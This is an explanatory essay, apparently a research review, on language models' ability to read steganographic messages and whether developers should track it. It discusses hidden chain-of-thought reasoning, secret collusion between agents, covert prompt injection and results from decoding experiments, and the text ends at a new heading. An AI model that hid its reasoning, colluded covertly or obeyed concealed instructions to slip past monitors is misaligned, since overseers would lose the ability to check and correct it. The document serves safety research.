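# The ability of language models to read hidden messages, and whether to track it as a dangerous capability

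## What steganography is and what reading it involves

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody but the intended reader suspects it is there. The carrier may be a letter, a photograph, a sound recording or computer code. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, trace the practice to antiquity. Herodotus tells how a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet warned the Greeks of Xerxes' hostile plans.

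For most of that history, people hid and read the messages themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do some of both. A model that can read hidden messages can help defenders find them, but it can also receive messages that its user never sees. Whether AI developers should track this skill as a danger depends partly on what it consists of.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, posed the standard puzzle in steganography. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and passes on only what he can understand and finds harmless. He would end the correspondence if they sent a page of cipher, so they need letters that seem ordinary but also carry the plan.

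In Simmons's version, the warden allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners therefore attach a string of check bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) to each letter to prove who wrote it. As Simmons later summarized in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if a letter carries *r* check bits, the prisoners can use a smaller number *l* of them for a hidden message, leaving *r* − *l* to guard against forgery. The visible letter does not change. With 20 check bits, for instance, 8 could carry one character of the escape plan and 12 would still protect the letter.

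According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the puzzle to draw academic attention to a problem in nuclear arms control that was still secret. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider whether the other's equipment could secretly transmit more than that.

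Steganography conceals the existence of a message, whereas encryption conceals only its content. Anyone can see that an encrypted message is there, and its presence alone can raise suspicion about the sender, as it would if a soldier were caught sending one to a hostile government. People often combine the two by encrypting a message and then hiding the result. Digital watermarking uses similar techniques to show who owns a film or a song. Everybody may know that the watermark is there, and the opponent tries to destroy it. A warden looking for steganography succeeds as soon as he notices that a letter carries something extra.

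Some wardens only read messages, while others also alter them. In one case that Anderson and Petitcolas mention, a censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which preserved the ordinary meaning but not the hidden one. The recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

### The roles, and a worked example

Research on language models uses different names for the same roles. The *cover text* is the ordinary-looking content in which the message is hidden. The *encoding rule* is the convention for representing the message in that content. The *encoder* is the model that hides the message, and the *decoder* is the model that tries to recover it. The warden is now called the *monitor*, and is a person or a model that reads the same content and looks for anything suspicious.

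Older methods edit an existing text by swapping synonyms, rephrasing sentences or adjusting the spaces. With a language model, the encoder can instead write a new text that carries the message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 148 methods, describes this shift as one of the main changes that language models have brought.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models hide and recover short phrases, includes an example text that opens with the words "That old union was soon made the first". The rule is to count the letters in each word and write 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

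| Word | That | old | union | was | soon | made | the | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The result, 01110011, is 115 in binary, and 115 is the standard computer code for a lowercase "s". The text continues in the same way for 96 words, which encode the twelve characters of "serene lakes".

### Three steps of reading

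A reader who gets from that opening to the letter "s" has done up to three separate things.

The first is *noticing* that a message may be present. Here the stilted, wandering prose is a hint. Noticing a message doesn't require decoding it. Yan and colleagues describe detection as a yes-or-no judgement, in which a program scores each text and flags those above a threshold.

The next step is *extracting* the symbols. The reader has to count the letters in each word, in order, and write down the zeros and ones, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. A reader who miscounts "first" as four letters gets 01110010, which is an "r", and one who skips a word shifts every later bit by one place and loses the rest of the message.

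*Reconstructing* the message means splitting the string into groups of eight and looking up each group in the code table. If the sender encrypted the message before hiding it, a reader may extract every symbol correctly and still have only encrypted text. Tailor and colleagues test the last two steps separately by giving the decoder the correct string of symbols and asking only for the message.

People and models begin these steps with different information. Some methods use zero-width characters, or letters from another alphabet that look identical to Latin ones. A person looking at the screen can't see the difference, but a program that processes the underlying character codes receives it as part of its input, though it may fail to interpret it.

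### Reading with and without the rule

In *rule-given decoding*, the decoder is told the encoding rule and only has to apply it. In *rule-free decoding*, it has only the text, and must first work out that there is a rule and what it is. Rule-free decoding is much harder, so a claim that a model "can read hidden messages" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it refers to.

A decoder may also know the code but have to find where the message is hidden. In the experiment that produced "serene lakes", the instructions to the encoder and decoder specified that each character be written as eight bits, but not where in the text the bits should go. The researchers found the word-length pattern afterwards, and they do not claim that the encoder chose it on purpose.

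A reader who doesn't know the encoding rule has to search for it, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Suppose the reader already suspects that the message is hidden in whether each word's length is odd or even. Odd may stand for 1 or for 0, and a character may begin at any of eight positions, so this one feature allows sixteen readings. First letters, punctuation, line breaks and spacing each add more. The reader can stop when one reading makes sense, but a very short message is weak confirmation because it could appear by chance. If odd and even lengths are as random as coin tosses, eight ordinary words will spell some lowercase letter about one time in ten, because 26 of the 256 possible patterns stand for lowercase letters. Five such letters in a row will appear by chance about once in 90,000 tries, and few of those would form a word.

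In the classical theory, Anderson and Petitcolas assume, as cryptographers do, that the warden knows the rule for hiding messages, so security must rest on a secret key that the prisoners share. Many experiments with language models use no key and rely only on keeping the rule secret, so a monitor that learned the rule could read the messages.

### Capacity

The *capacity* of a hidden channel is how much hidden information a given amount of cover text can carry. Researchers usually state it in bits per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The word-length rule carries one bit per word. At eight bits per letter, a five-letter message needs 40 words, and a 60-character sentence needs 480, roughly a page. With a code of five bits per letter, enough for the alphabet and little else, the five-letter message would need only 25 words. Another common rule spells the message with the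 first letters of successive sentences. The same message then needs only five sentences, but at ordinary length these may well total more than 40 words.

Hidden channels in text carry little information because each hidden bit uses up a free choice of words, and good prose leaves few of them. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the invasion of Britain that has reached the words "Gaius Julius". A good language model gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 percent, so the next word can carry almost no hidden information. The entropy of the next word, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* runs over the probabilities of the possible words, measures this freedom. It is 1 bit for two equally likely words and 0.29 bits for two words with probabilities of 95 and 5 percent. An encoder whose text keeps exactly the statistics of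 ordinary writing cannot, on average, hide more bits in a word than this entropy.

An encoder can ignore the limit, but the text then reads less naturally. Tailor and colleagues had a monitor score texts for oddness, showing it only the task and the answer. In about 98 percent of comparisons, it rated Gemini-3.5-Flash's texts that hid a message in their word lengths as odder than the model's ordinary answers. Capacity figures therefore mean little without some account of how natural the text looks.

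Software can hide much more than one bit per word when it has access to all the probabilities that a model computes for each next token. Norelli and Bronstein built a program that uses a small model on a laptop to hide a whole text in a different, plausible text with the same number of tokens. This works because meaningful text is predictable and so contains less information than its length suggests. When they tried to hide a random string of characters, the cover text was no longer plausible. Some similar programs come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, no monitor can detect the message. But without such a purpose-built tool, a model asked to hide or find a message while writing an answer has no access to these probabilities, and the channel usually carries little information.

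### Messages and hidden reasoning

So far the hidden content has been a message that the encoder already had, but a model could also hide its reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers read it to check what the model is doing. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours, and one of its small tasks can illustrate all three. A switch starts at 0, and the model follows a list of instructions to change it or keep it. For "change, keep, change, change", the successive states are 1, 1, 0, 1.

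In *steganographic messaging*, a model takes information it already has and hides it in other text. For example, a model given the digits 1, 1, 0, 1 could record them in an answer about the speed of a train by putting the first, second and fourth words in bold.

In *encoded reasoning*, a model works through a problem step by step in an illegible format, without trying to make the text look innocent. The model receives the instructions instead of the digits, along with a code in which "overshadow" means 1 and "disclaim" means 0. It writes each state in this code as it works it out, so 1101 becomes "overshadow overshadow disclaim overshadow". A reader cannot follow the reasoning but can see that the text is suspicious.

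In *steganographic reasoning*, a model carries out the computation inside text that appears to be about something else. For example, it might appear to be trying out combinations of items to pack under a weight limit. It packs item A in the first, second and fourth attempts but not the third. This looks like an ordinary list of trial packings, but the model is using item A to record the state of the switch, and it uses that record to work out the next state.

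In messaging, one model writes and another reads. In both kinds of reasoning, the model must read its own encoded text for that text to contribute to the reasoning. A model that computes all four states internally and then writes them down has only sent a message, and Schulz and colleagues carefully distinguish this from reasoning through the text. Steganography also differs from an unfaithful chain of thought, in which the displayed reasoning doesn't match the real reasoning but need not conceal any computation. Researchers don't use the terms consistently. Some apply "steganographic" to reasoning that is merely illegible, and others use "encoded reasoning" for reasoning that is disguised.

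### "Dual-use" and "dangerous capability"

Yan and colleagues call text steganography "dual-use in nature". It can protect private correspondence or get a text past a censor, but it can also carry messages between people planning a crime. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat an account that Margaret Thatcher "apparently" had the government's word processors hide each user's identity in the spacing between words, to catch ministers who leaked documents. Reading hidden messages is also dual-use, because a model that can read a concealed instruction can warn its user about it but could also follow it.

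AI developers use the term *dangerous capability* for an ability that they test for because, past some level, it could enable severe harm. The usual examples are helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. The tests measure what a model can do at its best, which testers bring out through prompting, tools or extra training, a process called *elicitation*. They don't measure what the model is inclined to do without elicitation. Schulz and colleagues prompted and trained their models to hide their reasoning, and they present the results as an estimate of the most that such models can learn. They make no claim about how likely the behaviour is to arise in ordinary use.

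## Three views on whether the ability is dangerous

When OpenAI tracks a capability, it measures its models' progress and builds safeguards against the resulting risks, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both take time and money, so a developer needs a reason to track a skill. Few researchers have said outright whether developers should track the ability to read hidden messages. Most were writing for some other purpose, and each view below combines reasons from several of them.

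### Track it

The proposal to test language models regularly for steganography comes from *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024). In *secret collusion*, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, coordinate against their designers' rules and hide this in ordinary-looking messages. Governments were then setting up institutes to test new models, and the researchers wanted those institutes to test continually for steganography.

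A later blog post from the same project, *Secret Collusion*, begins with a remark by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that if computers started talking to each other in a language people can't understand, people would unplug them. The group answers that people might not notice when computers start doing this, so regular tests of steganographic ability should serve as a proxy.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) and *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) instead start from monitoring, which means reading what a model writes to catch misuse or bad intentions. A model that could hide information in harmless text might defeat this monitoring.

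Together, these reasons make the following case:

1. A hidden message conveys nothing to a model that cannot read it. This applies to an instruction in a web page, a note from another model, and reasoning that a model has disguised for its own later use.
2. Reading is therefore a precondition of three harms: *covert injection* (planting instructions that a model reads and its user does not), collusion between models, and hidden reasoning.
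3. Models don't need any wish to deceive in order to start using the ability, because ordinary incentives can be enough.
4. A safety argument that relies on reading a model's chain of thought fails if the model can hide its reasoning. Whoever makes the argument must first show that the model cannot.
5. Testers can measure the ability now, while it is still limited, and it will probably grow.

Developers should therefore test each new model for it and treat a rise as an early warning of all three harms.

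Motwani and colleagues list what sender and receiver must share, and their list supports the idea of a common precondition. They consider three families of methods: edits to an existing text, methods that are secure against any opponent with realistic computing power, and methods that are secure against any opponent regardless of computing power. All of them require a shared encoding rule and a shared decoding rule, but only some require secret keys or knowledge of the settings a model uses to generate text.

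Karpov makes a similar argument about hidden reasoning, that a model unable to hide a sequence of numbers it is given cannot hide one it has to work out itself. This precondition concerns writing, though, and most research in this area studies writing and reading together. These researchers do not claim that *reading* deserves its own place on the list.

If a harm requires the ability to read hidden messages, a model is at most as likely to cause the harm as it is to have the ability. A model that fails a thorough test is therefore unlikely to cause the harm, but one that passes may still lack other things the harm requires. Once every new model passes, this upper limit is 1 for all of them, and the test provides no further information about the risk. The test is useful as an early warning only while some models still fail, and only if the harm comes late enough for people to act.

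The test must also be thorough. A model that cannot decode a message unaided may be able to write and run a short program that does, so Motwani and colleagues included tool use in their evaluation.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a policy paper that isn't specifically about steganography, recommends that developers report "precursory capabilities" as soon as internal tests reveal them. Government institutes would then protect the information more strictly as a capability moved through a series of zones toward a red line. Someone who accepts the precondition argument could put reading hidden messages in an early zone.

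The claim about incentives rests on a short calculation. Motwani and colleagues write an agent's score as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* measures success at its main goal, such as profit, and *h* measures how well it respects the conditions on that goal. Collusion raises *g* whether or not it is secret, but lowers *h* only if overseers notice. Suppose two trading agents earn 10 points each by trading honestly and 14 each by colluding, but lose 8 each if they are caught. Honest trading then scores 10, open collusion 6 and secret collusion 14. Training that rewards a high score will favor secret collusion even if the agents have nothing like an intention to deceive.

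This assumes that the agents can hide their messages perfectly and without any downside. The same researchers point out that a hidden channel generally carries less information than an open one. If that cut the gain from 4 points to 1, and overseers still caught the agents half the time, secret collusion would score 11 − 4 = 7 on average, less than honesty would. The incentive to collude therefore depends on how well the agents can hide their messages, which is a good reason to measure that skill.

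A *safety case* is a developer's step-by-step argument that its system will probably not cause a disaster. Developers have mostly argued that their models lack the necessary abilities. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) suggests an argument that might replace this one as models improve. Testers would first show that a model cannot complete a dangerous task without writing out intermediate steps. Building a biological weapon or escaping from a server, for example, probably takes more reasoning than a model can do in a single internal pass. A monitor would then read the chain of thought and catch any steps towards such a task.

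The chain of thought could be an incomplete or dishonest record of how the model reached its answer, and could contain irrelevant reasoning, as long as dangerous reasoning could not go through it unnoticed. Schulz identifies two main ways for this to fail. The model might not put its reasoning into words at all, or it might encode the reasoning so that readers miss it. The safety case is therefore incomplete until the developer has good evidence that the model can't hide its reasoning, even if nobody has ever caught it doing so.

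The weakest part of the case for tracking is the assumption that one ability lies behind all three harms. Each harm requires a different kind of reading, and none requires reading alone.

| Harm | Who chooses the encoding rule | What the model needs besides reading |
|---|---|---|
| Covert injection | An outsider | A tendency to obey what it has read |
| Collusion | The models, or someone who instructs them | Skill at hiding messages, a partner who knows the rule, and an incentive |
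| Hidden reasoning | The model, or someone who instructs or trains it | The ability to compute in the disguised text |

For covert injection, the model may have to work out a stranger's encoding rule from the text alone. Colluding models have to share a rule, and if they can't agree on one beforehand, each has to guess what the other will choose, as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. A model that hides its own reasoning knows the rule but has to apply it at every step. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, so a single score might reflect the risk of one harm but not another.

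The link to covert injection is also the least developed. It appears in the blog post only as an open question about whether hidden messages could be used to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules.

The researchers who want continued testing are worried about the trend and don't claim that the ability is already dangerous. The most capable model Motwani and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and they judged that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk. Zolkowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about well-designed monitors but added that this could change.

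### Do not track it separately

No published work appears to defend this view outright, but its parts come from serious sources and fit together well:

1. Reading codes is part of general competence. It requires a model to follow a rule exactly, keep its place in a long text and recognize standard formats, and programming requires the same.
2. A skill is a dangerous capability only if it removes a real obstacle on a believable path to harm.
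3. On most such paths, reading hidden text removes little. Conspirators already have good software for hiding messages, and an attacker who gets a model to read an instruction must still get the model to obey it.
4. Defenders need models that can read hidden messages, because they cannot otherwise find them.

Developers should therefore test for the harms themselves, and treat the reading of hidden messages as one ingredient among many.

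The second premise follows a definition by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). Musheno compares the path to harm to a ladder that leads up to a gate, the point at which a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm. The rungs are the actor's resources, such as money, expertise, materials and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI may add more. The same model can therefore make a great difference to one actor and none to another.

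An example from biology shows that testing one impressive skill alone can exaggerate the danger. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate trial, in which 153 people attempted laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the series of steps.

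CSIS lists six things that a dangerous-capability test should establish:

- the harmful outcome, and the threshold for it;
- the actor, and what that actor already has;
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human and physical obstacles that remain;
- whether the same capability also helps defenders.

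Suppose an attacker wants a company's email assistant to forward confidential files. The attacker can already write the request in plain text in an ordinary email. Hiding it removes the risk that an employee who opens the email will notice it. But a filter for invisible characters might block the email before it reaches the assistant. If it gets through, the assistant must still decode the request, act on it and have permission to send the files. A decoding score is evidence about only the first of these three requirements.

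A model's own skill adds even less for people who want to conspire with each other, because Norelli and Bronstein's program already hides one text inside another of the same length and runs on a laptop.

The same standard can also support tracking the ability. In Musheno's definition, a capability becomes *significantly* dangerous if it substantially increases the concealment with which someone can cause a harm, and the purpose of steganography is concealment. Musheno also allows the actor to be the model itself. An agent whose messages all pass an overseer can't fall back on a laptop program, so the ability to read and write hidden messages might provide most of what it still needs to cause a concealed harm. The marginal-harm argument is therefore much stronger for human misuse than for models that act against their overseers.

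OpenAI's rules for choosing what to track are similarly demanding. A risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Reading a hidden message harms nobody in itself, so any severe harm must come from what the model does next. Supporters of tracking could reply that finding software flaws also harms nobody in itself, yet AI developers test models for that ability.

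The claim about general competence is only partly convincing. A separate test is unnecessary if models' ability to read hidden messages rises steadily with their scores on ordinary tests. But ordinary tests will miss the ability if it rises suddenly or differs widely between models that are otherwise about equally good.

Defenders need the ability, which is a good reason not to suppress it. Motwani and colleagues discuss removing material about steganography from training data, but note that thorough filtering is difficult and can make a model worse. A developer who filtered every model's training data this way would also weaken the models it uses as monitors. Developers still have reason to measure the ability. One who wants its monitors to keep up with other models has to test how well both can read hidden messages, and the last item on the CSIS list requires a test of this kind.

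Karpov's *NEST* also supports measuring the ability, even though Karpov argued against a safeguard for now. After testing 34 models, Karpov concluded that monitoring for steganographic reasoning in response to prompts was "not yet required", but called for continuous evaluation in the same sentence.

The view is most persuasive as a claim about priorities. A developer with a limited testing budget may learn more from checking whether an assistant leaks files than from checking whether it can count letters.

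### Track something narrower

It is also possible to think that hidden messages matter, but that "reading hidden messages" is too broad a thing to measure. The case for a narrower target can be put like this:

1. A broad score combines several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.
2. Only some of these abilities would stop an overseer from noticing what a model is doing.
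3. If a monitor can read a message as well as its intended receiver can, the message is not really hidden.
4. Developers should therefore measure what actually defeats oversight.

The researchers behind these ideas have identified the narrower targets without proposing them as entries on a developer's list.

Researchers commonly have one model hide a message and another recover it, then count how often the message gets through. Tailor and colleagues recommend evaluating the two roles separately, because a combined score doesn't show why a message failed to get through. The encoder may never have hidden the message properly, or the message may be intact in the text and the decoder missed it. In the second case, a better decoder might later recover the message from the same text.

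Steganographic reasoning is one candidate for a narrower target. Schulz and colleagues start from the same kind of safety argument as Schulz's roadmap: if a task takes too much reasoning for a model to do internally, and the chain of thought shows no sign of it, the model isn't doing it. They write that this argument holds if steganographic reasoning, essentially the only exception, can be ruled out.

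Steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning are less of a threat to this argument. Messaging doesn't help the model think, so a task too long to do internally is still too long. Encoded reasoning does help, but the monitor can detect that something is wrong and intervene. Only steganographic reasoning both helps the model and looks harmless to the monitor. A developer who tested for messaging would be tracking an ability that, as the title of their paper indicates, is much easier to learn.

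Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest that this may be because current training does little to reward it, because models have too little control over what they write in their chain of thought, or because the skill is hard to learn. A capability test would not detect a change in what training rewards. If a developer began to penalize suspicious-looking reasoning during training, that might push models to hide it, so the developer would have to track its training methods as well as its test scores.

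This target covers only one of the three harms. Two trading agents can fix a price just by passing each other a number, and an assistant can obey a hidden instruction without doing any hidden reasoning.

The other candidate is the difference between what the receiver and a monitor can get out of the same text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rarely use steganography for its own sake. Simmons's prisoners wanted to escape, and an escape would eventually have been visible. Similarly, if a model's reasoning contains hidden hints for passing a set of software tests, a model that can read the hints will pass more often than an equally capable one that cannot. The paper calls this difference in benefit the *steganographic gap*.

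They prefer it to asking whether a text looks suspicious, because strange text can be harmless and a hidden message can look normal. The classical alternative is to compare the text with writing known to contain no hidden messages. This is circular for a model's reasoning, because collecting such a sample requires already knowing which reasoning contains hidden messages.

The gap depends on the task and the monitor, so the same text can have a large gap against a weak monitor and none against a strong one. The gap is therefore a good measure of whether oversight is working, since installing a better monitor reduces the risk. It fits less well on a list of capabilities, where each entry is supposed to describe the model. A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot know what monitor its users will have, if any.

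### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Schulz's kind of safety case requires the developer to show that a model cannot hide its reasoning, whereas the CSIS account requires a tester to show that a skill brings some actor closer to a harm. When there is little evidence, the first standard favors tracking the ability and the second favors waiting. Experiments cannot settle which standard to use.

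Evidence can, however, help with four other questions:

1. **How well do models read hidden messages, with and without the encoding rule?** The early-warning argument works best if some models still fail. If nearly all of them succeed, a pass no longer says much, and the narrower measures become more attractive.
2. **Does the ability grow, and does it grow in step with general competence?** Steady growth alongside other skills would make a separate test less necessary. Sudden jumps would make it more so.
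3. **Does reading lead to each of the harms?** A model might read a hidden instruction and ignore it, fail to agree on a code with another model, or be able to pass messages but not reason in them. Each of these would break a different link in the precondition argument.
4. **Who gains more from the ability, those who hide messages or those who look for them?** If monitors improve at least as fast as the models they watch, then better reading may make oversight stronger overall. If they fall behind, the steganographic gap will widen even though every model is getting better at reading.

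## How well models read hidden messages

Models differ widely in how well they read hidden messages, even when they see the same text and know the same rule. In one recent comparison, three models tried to decode the same 158 texts. One recovered 157 of the messages, another 19, and the third only one. The implications for the early-warning argument depend on what such figures measure, because the usual score combines the reader's skill with the writer's.

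### What the usual score leaves out

Most studies use *end-to-end recovery*, in which one model hides a message, another tries to recover it, and the researchers check whether the result matches the original. Zolkowski and colleagues, for example, counted a message as failed whenever the decoder could not reconstruct it. This is a sensible test of whether two models can communicate, but it is a flawed measure of reading, because a decoder cannot recover a message that the encoder failed to put into the text.

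Tailor and colleagues designed their study to separate encoding failures from decoding failures. They used Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, smaller and cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote 400 texts under each of six encoding rules, for 7,200 in all. Every text answered an ordinary user's question and was supposed to hide a phrase of at most four words and 20 characters, such as "virtual care here". The researchers drew questions and phrases independently, so the subject of an answer gave no clue to the phrase inside it. Each model then decoded its own texts. The researchers gave it the question, the answer and the encoding rule, and told it that the answer hid a short phrase.

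The main addition is a *verifier*, an ordinary computer program that is given the phrase and checks whether a fixed procedure can rebuild it from the text. If the rule is to spell the phrase with the first letters of successive sentences, the program takes the first letter of each sentence and compares the result with the phrase. When the program succeeds and the decoder does not, the decoder missed a message that was there. When the program fails, the text may still contain the message in a form that the program does not check.

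The decoders recovered 4,821 phrases, or 67 percent, but this average conceals large differences. The table gives the number recovered out of 400.

| Encoding rule | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters of successive sentences | 395 | 316 | 243 |
| First letters of every other sentence | 380 | 288 | 35 |
| Base64, a standard code of 64 letters, digits and symbols | 341 | 345 | 330 |
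| Hexadecimal, a standard code with two digits per character | 343 | 290 | 324 |
| Swapping each letter for another by a fixed table | 350 | 152 | 286 |
| Binary, eight bits per character | 331 | 20 | 52 |

GPT-5.4-mini's score of 35 out of 400 on the every-other-sentence rule mostly reflects failures to write the hidden phrase rather than to read it. Under that rule, a 12-letter phrase needs at least 23 sentences, and 337 of GPT's 400 answers were too short for their phrases. In a companion evaluation, the researchers took 382 GPT texts that did not spell the intended phrase under this rule and compared the decoder's output with the letters actually present. The two matched in 287 cases, so the decoder had read those texts correctly even though they counted as failures in end-to-end recovery.

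The verifier also rebuilt the phrase from 168 texts that the decoders had failed to read. That is only about 7 percent of all the failures, but the true share of missed messages could be higher, because the verifier can't recognize every way of hiding a phrase.

Some successes involved little or no hiding. In the companion evaluation of six models and eight rules, Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recovered 9.3 percent of its messages, but in nearly three quarters of those cases the encoder had written the message out in its answer. The high Base64 scores in the table have a similar explanation. Claude left the phrase as a plain string of Base64 code in 352 of its 400 answers, and GPT did so in 329. The decoder had to recognize a standard format and convert it, a useful skill that barely tests the ability to read hidden text.

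### Patterns that nobody specified

Four of the six rules specify how to turn the phrase into symbols but not where to put them in the answer. A row of zeros and ones in travel advice would reveal the secret. Gemini never wrote such a row, but it recovered 331 of its 400 binary messages, so the bits must have been somewhere else.

The researchers inspected the texts and found two main hiding places. One was word length, odd or even, as in the "serene lakes" example. The other was the first letter of each word, with the first half of the alphabet standing for one bit and the second half for the other. They found similar patterns for the other codes and added six procedures to the verifier. The expanded program rebuilt the phrase from 706 more texts, 675 of them by Gemini. It recovered the phrase exactly in 507 of these, and in the rest it recovered the letters but not, for instance, the spaces.

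Anyone who searches a text for enough patterns will eventually find one by chance. To check for this, the researchers paired 1,500 texts with phrases that did not belong to them and ran the six procedures again. They found none, so chance is a poor explanation for the earlier 706 matches.

The added procedures also changed the ranking of the three encoders. With the original program, GPT ranked first, with a verified message in 49.4 percent of its texts, and Gemini ranked last, with 42.8 percent. With the expanded program, Gemini rose to 71.0 percent, while the other two hardly changed. A developer who relied on the original program would have mistaken the most capable encoder for the least capable.

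In 946 cases, about a fifth of all the successes, the decoder returned the right phrase even though the phrase was not written out in the text and none of the expanded program's procedures could find it. The decoder is very unlikely to have guessed the phrase, so it must have got it from the text somehow. This ought to worry anyone who hopes to audit what models send each other, because the program failed to find the message even with the text, the rule and the answer, and a monitor would normally have only the text.

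### Finding the symbols, extracting them and guessing

Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same texts. The 158 texts mentioned at the start carried their messages in odd and even word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of these messages, GPT recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. On 162 texts that used the two halves of the alphabet, Gemini recovered 158, and GPT and Claude recovered one each. All three could read nearly every message that appeared as a plain string of Base64 or hexadecimal code, so GPT and Claude probably failed at extracting the symbols from the text rather than at decoding them.

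Gemini had some advantages. It had written 153 of the 158 texts, so the patterns may have suited it. The researchers also ran GPT at a low reasoning setting, gave Claude a fixed reasoning budget and left Gemini at its default. The gap is large enough to be meaningful despite these differences, but GPT and Claude could score higher than they did here.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave Claude and GPT different kinds of help with 72 of Gemini's texts, 12 for each of the six added patterns.

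| Task, out of 72 texts | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the message with the original instructions | 5 | 16 |
| Recover the message with instructions for extracting the symbols | 57 | 30 |
| Copy out the symbols exactly, with the same help | 31 | 29 |
| Rebuild the message from the model's own list of symbols | 25 | 29 |
| Rebuild the message from the correct list of symbols | 56 | 72 |

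Claude went from recovering 5 messages to recovering 57 once it knew where to look and how to read off the symbols, and it still recovered the original 5. It could already do most of the decoding but didn't know the pattern. The same instructions helped GPT less, as it recovered 22 new messages but failed on 8 it had recovered before. When the researchers gave GPT the correct symbols, it rebuilt every message, so its main difficulty is extracting the symbols. Claude still failed on 16 texts when given the correct symbols, so it sometimes has trouble rebuilding the message too.

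The instructions helped Claude a lot by marking where the hidden message began and ended. The researchers had used the answer to locate these points, which a real decoder would have to find itself. For early warning, though, the jump from 5 to 57 matters more than this caveat. A tester who used only the original instructions would have reported that Claude could barely read these messages, even though a few lines of explanation were enough to change the result.

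Word lengths were especially hard. Even with full instructions, neither model copied out a perfect list of symbols for any of the 12 texts. This standard is strict because a 12-character phrase requires 96 correct symbols in a row, and a reader who gets each word right 98 percent of the time would produce a perfect list only about one time in seven. Models also process text as tokens, which makes it harder for them to count letters. A short program, such as the verifier, doesn't have this difficulty.

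Despite those imperfect lists, Claude recovered the exact message from 6 of the 12 texts, and GPT from 3, when asked for the message directly. These requests were separate from the ones for the lists, so the models may have read more carefully the second time. But a reader can also make a few mistakes and still get the right phrase, because English is predictable. One wrong bit can turn a "d" into an "e", and someone who gets "meeia molds us" may well realize the first word should be "media".

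The researchers tested how closely Gemini's answers followed the text by editing messages it had already read correctly. They had a model rewrite each message in three ways, which were keeping the hidden phrase, replacing it with another, and changing one of its characters. The decoding instructions stayed the same, and the verifier confirmed that each new text carried the intended phrase.

When the hidden phrase stayed the same, Gemini returned it in 59 of 60 cases. When the phrase changed completely, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49, so it was reading the hidden content rather than inferring a likely phrase from the subject of the answer. But when only one character changed, it returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, the edited phrase in four and something else in ten. It read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", "pcean trash" (an altered "ocean trash") as "pecan trash",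 and "save our pbst" as "save our pets".

The most likely explanation is that Gemini corrects what looks like a spelling mistake. It followed the text when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", which still contains only real words. But it also returned "tolar is clean" uncorrected, so it doesn't correct misspellings consistently. Most of the small edits the researchers list produced misspellings, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its implausibility. It also doesn't show whether Gemini misread the symbols or read them correctly and then corrected the result.

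If the researchers had scored these answers against the original phrase, as an end-to-end test does, all 44 would have counted as correct, even though the encoded text no longer matched that phrase. Repairing errors helps a decoder when the message is ordinary English, as all the test phrases were. It would not help with a password or an account number, where no character is more plausible than another. Scores on English phrases may therefore overstate how reliably a model can read hidden passwords or account numbers.

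In a similar case from the companion evaluation, a rule required four keywords in successive sentences, each directly after a word of a given type, such as a noun or a verb. Gemini, as encoder, misplaced the keywords in 140 texts, so applying the rule strictly gave different words. As decoder, Gemini returned the intended keywords in 132 of these texts and the strict reading in none. It seems to have inferred what the writer meant. In its short answers under the alternating rule, GPT more often reported what was literally in the text. Which model reads better depends on whether the goal is to recover the sender's intention or the contents of the text.

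### Drawings with no agreed rule

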